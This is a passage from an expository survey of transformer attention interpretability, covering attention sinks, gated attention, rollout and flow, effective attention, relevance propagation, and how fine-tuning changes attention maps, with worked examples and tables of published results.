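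Formulas also differ in how they score tokens near the end of a text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, divide the attention a token receives by the number of tokens that can attend to it. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, divide it by the full length of the text. In the same 64-token example, the last token scores 1.6% by the first formula and 0.02% by the second. Gu and colleagues also found that their measure of attention to the first token tends to fall as texts get longer, so they compare models at a fixed length.

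### What averaging over heads hides

Suppose two heads attend to two tokens. One head gives the tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each token, the same as if each head had weighted the tokens equally.

The heads' outputs can be very different, however. Suppose the first head's values are 1 for the first token and 0 for the second, and the second head's values are 0 and 1. Each head then outputs 0.9 with the specialised weights and 0.5 with equal weights. If the two heads swapped their specialised weights, each would output 0.1, but the average attention would still be 0.5 for each token. Averaging a teacher model's maps before transplanting them into another model also loses the information about which head attends to which token.

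Even an average for a single head may combine several kinds of behaviour. After setting aside the large share of attention that goes to attention sinks, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) attributes 82.7% of the remaining attention across all 1,024 heads in the language model Mistral-7B to 12 operations, such as attending to the previous token. Most heads mix several of these operations, and in the median head the most common one accounts for less than a quarter of the non-sink attention.

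### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that draw a lot of attention despite carrying little information. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones as the first token and strong delimiters in left-to-right language models, special marker tokens in BERT, and background patches in models that process images. In widely used language models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

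A common explanation is that softmax makes every head's attention weights sum to 1, even when no token is relevant to the head's function. Such a head can still avoid disturbing the model's computation by giving most of its weight to a token with a very small value vector.

Gu and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without the constraint that attention weights sum to 1. They counted the heads in which the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average. With ordinary softmax, 18.2% of heads exceeded this threshold. When they replaced softmax with a function that scores each token separately, and rescaled the new weights to make them comparable, 0.4% did. The loss, which measures prediction error, was 3.73 with softmax and 3.70 without it. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss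 rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10. The models could thus do about equally well with or without sinks.

The first token easily becomes a sink because it can attend only to itself. Every later token mixes the values of several tokens, which evens out their differences, so the first token's vector stands out. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that the next feed-forward block greatly amplifies this contrast until the first token's key matches most queries. When they prevented a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens, it also became a sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Llama-2-7B, in which forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself raised the share of heads where it was a sink from 0.7% to 84%.

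A token can carry little information and still be necessary to a trained model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a model processing a continuous stream of text collapses if it discards the first few tokens.

### How sinks change the other averages

If sinks receive a share s of the attention, the mass of any other group G is

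M(G) = (1 − s) × p(G)

where p(G) is the group's share of the attention that doesn't go to sinks. Suppose the image has 20% of that remaining attention in two models, but sinks take 50% of the total in one and 20% in the other. The image's mass is 0.10 in the first model and 0.16 in the second. One model appears to attend to the image 60% more, although both divide their non-sink attention in the same way.

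Ordinary training choices can produce differences this large. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 7 billion parameters and measured the share of heads with a sink. Two models that differed only in the design of their feed-forward blocks predicted text equally well, both reaching a perplexity of 10.1, but 46.0% of heads had a sink in one model and 69.3% in the other.

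Sinks can also become more common as a model improves. In the same study, increasing the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowered the perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5 and raised the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 63.3%. A better-trained model may therefore give less of its attention to meaningful words. But the relationship isn't reliable, since one change to the learning rate raised the share to 56.8% while worsening the perplexity to 10.7.

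Fine-tuning affects sinks to varying degrees. Gu and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B and its chat-tuned version barely differed, with a first-token sink in 92.5% of heads in the original and 92.9% in the chat version. But *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning language models to transcribe speech created new sinks at tokens with little meaning, such as the markers around the audio and video, in addition to the existing sink at the first token.

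Anand and colleagues then added a penalty during fine-tuning that kept other tokens' vectors from resembling the first token's, which removed the new sinks. The table shows the percentage of words the models got wrong. Higher compression means the model receives fewer audio or video tokens.

| Task | Compression | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 4 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
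| Audio only | 16 | 4.83 | 3.91 |
| Audio only | 32 | 12.92 | 11.50 |
| Lip-reading | 1 | 25.84 | 25.63 |
| Lip-reading | 5 | 45.19 | 34.08 |
| Audio and video | 16 and 5 | 4.15 | 3.72 |

The penalty helped most when the input was heavily compressed and made almost no difference otherwise. Anand and colleagues conclude that the new sinks were harmful under compression. This is plausible, but the penalty changes the tokens' vectors as well as the attention they receive, so either change could have caused the improvement.

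### Sinks inside the group being measured

Leaving the first token out of the average doesn't solve the problem if the chosen group of tokens contains other sinks. Zhang and colleagues looked for image sinks in ten vision-language models, defining them as image tokens that receive at least 100 times their equal share of attention and lie outside the object in question. In the most affected layer of each model, these sinks received between 2% and 81% of the attention within the image. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder, but image sinks received 2% in the first and 24% in the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' different language models.

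They then altered the keys of the image sinks, leaving the queries and values alone. In four models, this moved 10–21 percentage points of the question's attention from the image back to a sink in the text. Accuracy changed by at most three points, and in Qwen3-VL-8B it stayed at 73%. Attention to the image can therefore fall substantially with little effect on accuracy. The sinks had held 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3–16% of the attention layer's output, measured by vector length.

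Image sinks are also unstable. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) found the extreme internal values that usually accompany them in 10 of 25 vision-language models. The share of images that produced these values differed by up to 87 percentage points between adaptations of the same language model. In nine of the ten models, changing pixels by no more than 1/255 of their range could create or remove the extreme values. The models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93–100% of attempts.

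However, some sinks matter, so it would be a mistake to discard all of them from the average. In the Gemma-4 models, image sinks have values of ordinary size, and Zhang and colleagues found that editing their keys changed the output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink in image transformers. Some have tiny values and let a head do nothing, while others have values of ordinary size and send the same information to many tokens. Setting the values of the first kind to zero hardly changed the model's representations, but removing the contribution of the second kind did change them. Both kinds look the same in an attention map, so a researcher has to examine the values to tell them apart.

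### Gated attention

Gated attention gives a head another way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the token it is updating:

gated output = output × sigmoid(xW)

Here x is the token's vector, W is a learned matrix, and sigmoid maps any number into the range 0 to 1. A gate near 0 shuts off the head's output, so the head no longer has to do this by attending to a token with a tiny value.

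Qiu and colleagues trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens each. The next table compares each version's attention to the first token, averaged over heads and layers, with its perplexity and its scores on tests of common sense (HellaSwag), general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Version | Attention to first token | Perplexity | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
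|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 | 73.07 | 58.79 | 52.92 |
| Separate gate for each number in a head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 74.64 | 60.82 | 55.27 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 74.50 | 60.05 | 54.44 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 74.34 | 60.06 | 53.15 |
| Gates that ignore the input | 36.4% | 5.917 | 73.64 | 59.02 | 52.40 |
| Gates that stay between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 74.05 | 60.05 | 52.75 |

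The best version improves every score and almost eliminates the sink, reducing the first token's share of attention in layer 21 from 83% to 4%. If we compared only the first two rows, we might conclude that the model improved because it wasted less attention on the first token.

The other versions make that explanation doubtful. Sharing the gates among all heads kept 85% of the improvement in perplexity, even though the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. Gates that couldn't close below 0.5 left the sink almost intact, yet they produced nearly half the improvement in perplexity and raised the MMLU score by 1.26 points. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the gate's non-linearity, which lets the attention layer compute more complex functions, and partly to its ability to shut off irrelevant output. Sun and colleagues also found that gating could eliminate sinks,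 but in their models it had little effect on perplexity.

Removing sinks may matter more for long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained smaller models on 3.5 trillion tokens, then extended the length of text they could process. On a test of long-text tasks, the gated model scored 79.77 at 32,000 tokens and the ungated model scored 79.50. After a further extension to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.82 at the new length and the ungated model scored 31.65. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that the ungated model's sinks adapt badly to the change in how the model encodes position.

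Gating also makes average attention harder to compare between models. When the first token's share falls from 46.7% to 4.8%, the share left for all other tokens rises from 53.3% to 95.2%. If the model divides that share in the same proportions as before, each other group's share grows by 79%. But the gates in that version have an average value of only 0.116, so a head may attend strongly to a token and pass on very little from it. Kim, Shin and Park note that Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, so this affects models in practical use.

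### Average weight and effect in routing between layers

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, directly compared the average weights on earlier results in a model with the effects of removing those results. The study concerns routing between layers, not attention between tokens. Instead of using ordinary residual connections, the model gives each attention or feed-forward block a mixture of earlier results, or sources, with softmax weights that sum to 1. A source's average weight is called its routing mass.

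The model had 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers grouped into blocks. It answered 200 artificial four-option questions about which value belonged to a given key. Javadov set the weight of one source to zero, rescaled the others, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

| Source | Mass into attention | Fall when removed | Mass into feed-forward | Fall when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
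| Original token embeddings | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |
| Latest completed block | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Older completed blocks | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | −0.193 |

For the feed-forward blocks, the current block had well over twice the attention mass of the original embeddings, but removing the embeddings did five times as much damage as removing the current block. The latest completed block had 9–10% of the mass, and removing it had almost no effect.

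This result comes from one small model that answered only 54% of the questions correctly on one artificial task. We can't use it to estimate how often average attention between tokens misleads in the same way. But we have the same reason to expect a mismatch in both cases, because the weight multiplies a vector without measuring the vector's size or usefulness.

Javadov also repeated the removals separately for the early, middle and late thirds of the model. The embeddings' effect on the feed-forward blocks came almost entirely from the early third, where removing the embeddings lowered the log-probability by 6.381. The effect was close to zero in the middle and late thirds, so an average over all layers gives weights that had little effect as much influence as the weights that mattered.

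## Do better ways of combining layers solve the problem?

Averaging over layers treats every attention weight as a link between two words, which is only accurate in the first layer. After that, the vector at each position mixes information from different words. In "Dinner was burnt", the first layer puts information from "Dinner" into the vector at "burnt". A later token that attends to "burnt" in the second layer may therefore be receiving information from "Dinner".

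In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this mixing in 12-layer BERT by using gradients to estimate each input token's share in every vector inside the model. A token's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. After the last layer, some other token had a larger share at 30% of positions. A linear map could still identify the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. But Brunner and colleagues object to adding up the attention a position receives across layers, because the position may contain a different mixture of tokens in each layer.

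Several methods correct for this mixing or for other things that attention weights leave out. They usually explain a single output better than raw attention does, but none explains why one model outperforms another.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention rollout follows information through the layers instead of averaging over them. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer to get one attention map A per layer, and replace it with

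Â = (A + I) / 2

where I is the identity matrix, in which every token gives itself a weight of 1. This represents the residual connection, which carries each token's old vector forward. They then multiply the maps of all L layers:

rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

Each entry of the result estimates how much a position in the last layer draws on one input token. This example has two tokens and two layers.

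| | Layer 1, to token 1 | Layer 1, to token 2 | Layer 2, to token 1 | Layer 2, to token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| From token 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On a plain average, token 1 gives 0.45 of its attention to itself and 0.55 to token 2, so it seems to draw mostly on token 2. Rollout halves all the weights and adds 0.5 to each token's weight on itself. Token 1's weights become (0.9, 0.1) in layer 1 and (0.55, 0.45) in layer 2, and token 2's weights in layer 1 become (0.3, 0.7).

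Information from token 1 can now reach token 1's final vector by two paths. It can stay at position 1 throughout, which contributes 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, or it can move to position 2 in the first layer and return in the second, which contributes 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. The total is 0.63, so according to rollout, token 1's final vector comes mostly from token 1 itself. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) also expresses rollout as a sum over paths.

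The result reverses even without the residual connection. Multiplying the original maps gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62. In the second layer, 90% of token 1's attention goes to position 2, but 60% of the content at position 2 came from token 1.

Attention flow uses the same adjusted weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and an algorithm finds the largest total flow between a final position and an input token. In the example, the flow from token 1 is 0.55 + 0.3 = 0.85 and the flow from token 2 is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. The two flows don't sum to 1 because the algorithm handles each input token separately. Flow is also much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the input length multiplies the computation by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout.

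They tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the model needs to base its prediction on "key". They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows how well each method's ranking of the tokens correlated with the ranking from this test.

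| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention in that layer | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow did far better than raw attention at the last layer, which is the one the classifier reads. Abnar and Zuidema didn't test a plain average over layers, so we don't know how much of the improvement over a single layer an average would have achieved.

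The results were much weaker for DistilBERT, a pretrained model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Its last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. In the small model, the corresponding correlations were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61.

Rollout makes some crude assumptions. It always assigns at least half of a token's first-layer vector to the token itself, whereas Brunner and colleagues' gradient measure put the median share at 30.6%. It also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*.

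Abnar and Zuidema also warn that the mask in models that generate text from left to right biases both methods towards early tokens. They tested only models without a mask. Suppose an input has two tokens, and in every layer the second divides its attention equally between itself and the first. After the adjustment for the residual connection, the second token keeps 0.75 of its own content per layer. Over 12 layers that leaves 0.75¹² ≈ 0.03, so rollout attributes 97% of the second token's final vector to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to.

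### The length of the value vectors

Rollout measures a token's contribution to a layer by its attention weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) instead multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it scales, which is the token's value after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a comma whose transformed value has length 1, and 0.2 to a noun whose transformed value has length 6. The comma contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the noun 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

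A vector with a weight of 0.2 contributes more than one with a weight of 0.8 only if it is more than four times as long. This is possible in BERT, where lengths in the most variable head ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. But it can't be common, because the standard deviation of the lengths in the average head was only 22% of their mean.

The mismatch is worse for some kinds of token than for others. BERT inserts a separator token after each text, and these separators tended to receive more weight when their vectors were shorter, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. As a result, separators and punctuation dominated BERT's attention when Kobayashi and colleagues looked at the weights alone, but contributed little when they also took length into account. In a translation model, combining weight with length matched words to their translations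 more accurately than the weights alone did.

However, a vector's length does not measure its direction. If two tokens contribute vectors of equal length in opposite directions, both tokens will look important even though their contributions cancel out.

### Effective attention

Part of an attention map may have no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens when an input has more tokens than there are numbers in each of a head's value vectors. For example, if three tokens have value vectors of one number each, 1, 2 and 3, then the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2. The difference between the two sets of weights, (0.2, −0.4, 0.2), gives 0 when multiplied by the values, so nothing later in the model can depend on it.

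For an input of n tokens and value vectors of d numbers, at least n − d dimensions of each token's list of n attention weights have no effect on the head's output. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so at least half of the dimensions have no effect for an input of 128 tokens, and at least 936 of them for 1,000 tokens.

Effective attention is what remains after subtracting the irrelevant part. In the example, it is (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) for both sets of weights. These numbers don't sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative, so we can't read them as shares. The "efficient" attention that Naim and Asher defend also requires the weights to sum to 1, which gives each token a third in the example. Both versions produce the correct output of 2, but effective attention ranks the third token highest, while efficient attention ranks all three equally. Removing the irrelevant part therefore doesn't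 settle which token mattered most.

*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) uses effective attention to repeat an earlier analysis of BERT. A classifier sorts the attention maps by visual pattern. A vertical stripe means most tokens attend to the same few tokens, usually separators. A block means tokens attend to others in the same sentence, which may reflect grammar or meaning. The table gives the percentage of maps with each pattern.

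| Task | Vertical, standard | Vertical, effective | Block, standard | Block, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (RTE) | 27.9 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 31.8 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| Question and answer (QNLI) | 27.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 29.3 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 35.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 36.0 |
| Review sentiment (SST-2) | 17.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 33.8 |

The correction changed the results considerably for the four tasks that involve two texts, but much less for SST-2, where the input is a single sentence. This may be because short inputs have less irrelevant attention to remove.

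Separators and punctuation generally lost weight in the last layer too, but the classification token, whose final vector BERT uses for its prediction, did not. Kobayashi and colleagues had found that this token contributed little, so the two corrections give different results for it.

Sun and Marasović also compared the attention maps before and after fine-tuning, and found that the last two layers changed most, whether they used standard or effective attention. The earlier finding about which layers change therefore also holds for effective attention, although the findings about which tokens receive attention do not. Neither kind of attention map shows whether the changes in those two layers improved the model's scores.

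### Tracing a prediction backwards

Rollout gives the same map whatever the model predicts. If a picture contains a cat and a dog, the map is identical whether we ask about the score for "cat" or the score for "dog". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, avoid this by replacing each layer's attention map with

Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

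Here ∇A is the gradient, which measures how much the score for the chosen class would change with each attention weight. R is each weight's relevance, a share of the score that the method passes back through the network. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ⁺ means setting negative results to 0. Chefer and colleagues then multiply the layers together as rollout does.

The method was tested on an image transformer by hiding the most relevant pixels first and measuring how accuracy fell. The score is the area under the accuracy curve, so lower is better.

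| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 |
| Rollout, all layers | 20.05 |
| Gradient and relevance, a layer near the input | 27.33 |
| Gradient and relevance, last layer | 18.01 |
| Gradient and relevance, all layers | 17.03 |

When attention was weighted by gradients and relevance, the last layer alone beat rollout over all layers. Combining the layers improved the score by only one more point. Most of the gain therefore came from weighting attention by its effect on the prediction rather than from a better way of combining layers.

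Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score for the model's answer and works backwards through the whole network, dividing the score among the units of each layer and keeping the total the same as far as possible. If two inputs contributed 6 and 4 to a unit with a value of 10, they receive 60% and 40% of that unit's relevance (its share of the score).

Attention multiplies a weight by a value, so LRP needs a rule for dividing the credit between them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes two rules. One treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the credit to the value. The other, AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half to each and passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. AttnLRP therefore credits the tokens that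 determined where a head attended, as well as the tokens whose content the head carried.

Splitting the credit equally makes the inputs' shares depend on how the multiplication is grouped, as You and colleagues show with the product of 2, 3 and 4. The three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 if a network computes (2 × 3) × 4 = 24, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). The function is the same either way, and setting any input to zero makes the output zero. In BERT models that classify reviews, You and colleagues found that treating the attention weights as constants agreed better with leave-one-out, particularly in the middle and later layers. But AttnLRP does better on tests that delete or insert many words in order of relevance.

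ALTI-Logit instead starts by splitting the score among the attention and feed-forward blocks, according to what each added to the final vector. It then traces the attention blocks' shares back to the input tokens by multiplying matrices across layers. This resembles rollout, but the matrices reflect the vectors each token contributes as well as the attention weights. ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' shares back to tokens, so part of the score remains assigned to layers.

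### How the methods compare on tests

Arras and colleagues compared these methods on a dataset of 29,000 sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They checked how often the verb's subject was among the two most relevant tokens, using only the sentences each model got right.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP, constant weights | AttnLRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
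| BERT-base | not tested | 68.8% | 77.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT2-small | 86.7% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT2-XL | 88.5% | 82.3% | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.0% | 69.0% | 88.4% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.4% | 74.7% | 88.5% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit was best for the GPT-2 models and AttnLRP for the Llama models, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. This is a serious problem for comparing models. Llama-3.2-3B seems to rely on the subject more consistently than GPT2-XL does according to AttnLRP, but seems to rely on it much less according to ALTI-Logit. The test also assumes that a model which chooses the right verb must have used the subject, so strictly speaking it measures whether an explanation is plausible.

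Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness more directly in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*. They blocked all attention to selected regions of the image in four vision-language models that write out their reasoning. The table shows how well each method predicted the effects on the probability of the model's text, where higher is better.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B | GLM-4.1V-9B | Seconds per 10 tokens (Qwen) |
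|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.010 |
| Attention averaged over all heads and layers | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.020 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.63 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.69 | 2.60 |
| Attention with learned head weights | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.024 |

Average attention was only slightly better than random scores, as it was in the other two models. Kang and colleagues' own method, in the last row, uses the same attention weights but replaces the equal average with a separate coefficient for each head. They fitted these coefficients on 2,000 examples in which they had blocked regions and measured the effects. The attention weights therefore contained a good deal of information about which regions mattered, and averaging them equally lost most of it.

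The learned method has an advantage in this test because Kang and colleagues trained it to predict the same kind of effect. It also gives us no common scale for comparing two models, because it was trained only to maximize the correlation between predicted and actual effects, which would stay the same if all the coefficients were doubled.

The results of removal tests can also depend on what replaces the removed part. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four models to classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They applied rollout to ViT-Tiny, a standard image transformer, and Grad-CAM, a gradient method for models that keep their features in a spatial grid, to the other three. They then removed pixels, starting with the most relevant, and replaced them with either zeros or a blurred version of the image. They measured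 how much confidence in the original prediction remained, with lower values being better. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy over the nine classes.

| Model and method | Balanced accuracy | Zeros | Blur | RISE, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 79.9% | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
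| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

Rollout was clearly the best of these explanations when zeros replaced the pixels, but almost the worst when the blurred image replaced them. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small defect may leave enough of it for the model to recognise. RISE, which hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and tests the model without using its internal values, beat the other methods on all four models when zeros replaced the pixels. On a second dataset, which contains photographs of industrial products, it beat only rollout.

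ViT-Tiny also had the best explanation in the test with zeros, even though it was the weakest classifier, so a model with more faithful explanations isn't necessarily a better model.

Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every such method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for an input to be absent, and that researchers should report those assumptions with their results.

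### Two good explanations and one performance gap

Suppose we had a perfect attribution method. Model A assigns a score of 6 to the right answer to a visual puzzle, and the method attributes 4 of that to the image and 2 to the question. Model B assigns the same answer a score of 3, with 1 from the image and 2 from the question. The whole gap of 3 then comes from the image. We could average such results over a benchmark to see whether this is typical.

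We would learn more from that than from average attention, but we still wouldn't know why the image contributes less in model B. Model B might attend to the image too little, or its value vectors or feed-forward blocks might process the image poorly, and the attributions could be the same in each case. Two models could also depend on the same inputs and still perform differently. For example, both might use the right numbers in an arithmetic problem, but one might add them incorrectly.

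Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations, which show causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Kang and colleagues did intervene by blocking part of an image, but this tests whether one model's output depends on that part and doesn't explain why another model scores higher.

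## Does attention explain why the order of fine-tuning matters?

Attention is easier to compare between two fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model than between unrelated models. Both versions have the same layers, heads and tokeniser, so they can be run on identical inputs with no differences in length or token count. Researchers still have to show that a difference in attention caused the difference in performance.

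### Where fine-tuning changes attention

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to find out why fine-tuning helps. They fine-tuned 12-layer BERT separately on seven language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. For each head, they wrote the attention maps from before and after fine-tuning as vectors of weights and calculated their cosine similarity. This is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 for identical vectors. For example, if a token's weights change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), the similarity is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47.

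The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. The fine-tuned models scored 35.9 points higher on average than BERT without fine-tuning. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the last two layers encode task-specific features and attributed the gain to these features.

Cosine similarity shows where attention changed, but not whether the change helped. Fine-tuning also adjusted the rest of the model, and much of the gain probably came from learning what the task was. Before fine-tuning, BERT scored 49.1% on a sentiment task with two possible answers and 31.7% on an entailment task with three, about what guessing would achieve.

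Another experiment in the same paper weakens the inference further. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the learned attention in parts of the fine-tuned models by making heads give every token the same weight. On each task, disabling certain single heads raised the score, with the largest gain ranging from 0.1 to 1.2 points depending on the task. Disabling the whole first layer raised the score on RTE, a small entailment task, by 3.2 points. On two other tasks, disabling a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points. A fine-tuned model can therefore lose the learned attention of an entire layer and do about as well or better. This doesn't rule out a large contribution from the last two layers together. One could test that by putting the pretrained attention maps back into both layers and measuring how much of the 35.9 points disappeared.

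Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, came closer to such a test. They confirmed in the 24-layer BERT-large that attention changes most in the last layers. They then reset one layer at a time to its pretrained parameters. Resetting any of the first 11 layers changed the model's final vectors little, while resetting later layers changed them more. But they reset the whole layer, including its feed-forward block, and measured the change in the vectors rather than in the score.

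They also fine-tuned pairs of models on the same data with different random seeds. Attention within these pairs diverged most in the last layers too, so a large difference there is normal even between models with the same training regime.

### A control task

Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, added a control that most before-and-after comparisons lack. They fine-tuned four models to find the scope of a negation, the words that "not" or "no" applies to. They suspected that attention heads would do this by making words in the scope attend most to the negation word. To measure this, they treated each head as a classifier that marks a word as negated if that word attends most to the negation word.

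In the control task, the models had to memorise an arbitrary label for every word in the vocabulary. Negation is irrelevant to this task, so if training on it changes attention to negation words just as much, the change isn't evidence that the model uses that attention to handle negation. The table gives the F1 score of the average head, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After control task | After negation task |
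|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12.1 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| BERT-large | 5.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |

These are averages over ten training runs. In the two smaller models, attention to negation rose only after fine-tuning on the relevant task. In BERT-large it rose by a third, but it rose slightly more in the control, where the model memorised arbitrary labels. In RoBERTa-large, too, the relevant task didn't raise it more than the control did. Yet BERT-large was better at finding negation scopes than BERT-base, with an F1 score of 95.1 against 92.8. Zhao and Bethard suggest that the large models may represent negation in some other way.

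### Arabic and English

Younes (2025) used before-and-after comparisons in the doctoral thesis *DeformAr* to investigate why transformers recognise names of people, places and organisations less well in Arabic than in English. Published F1 scores were above 92 for English BERT and 84.2 for an early version of AraBERT, although AraBERT had more pretraining data.

Younes used the same cosine measure as Kovaleva and colleagues to compare attention maps before and after fine-tuning. In both English and Arabic, the upper layers changed most. The changes were spread over many heads in English but concentrated in fewer heads in Arabic. In one example sentence from each language, the most altered English head shifted attention from a separator token towards the words, while the most altered Arabic head did the reverse.

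The matrices that produce the queries, keys and values hardly changed in either language. Younes suggests that small changes in earlier layers accumulate, so that later layers compute attention from different vectors.

In the thesis, Younes suggests that the English model may have adapted more broadly because it had more fine-tuning data, or that the Arabic model may have relied on superficial patterns, but didn't intervene on attention to test either possibility. The two models also differ in language, tokeniser, pretraining data and test set, so the comparison shows that attention differs along with performance but can't isolate how much attention contributes to the performance difference.

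### Sixty chains of programming tasks

Chen and colleagues sought to explain performance differences in a better-controlled comparison. They started every model from CodeBERT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained on source code, and varied only the fine-tuning tasks and their order.

| Task | What the model does | Examples | Language | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Decides whether a function is vulnerable | 26,400 | C | Accuracy |
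| Clone detection | Finds programs similar to a given one | 52,000 | C and C++ | MAP@R, a measure of ranking quality |
| Code repair | Rewrites faulty code | 122,000 | Java | BLEU |
| Code translation | Translates between two languages | 11,500 | Java and C# | BLEU |

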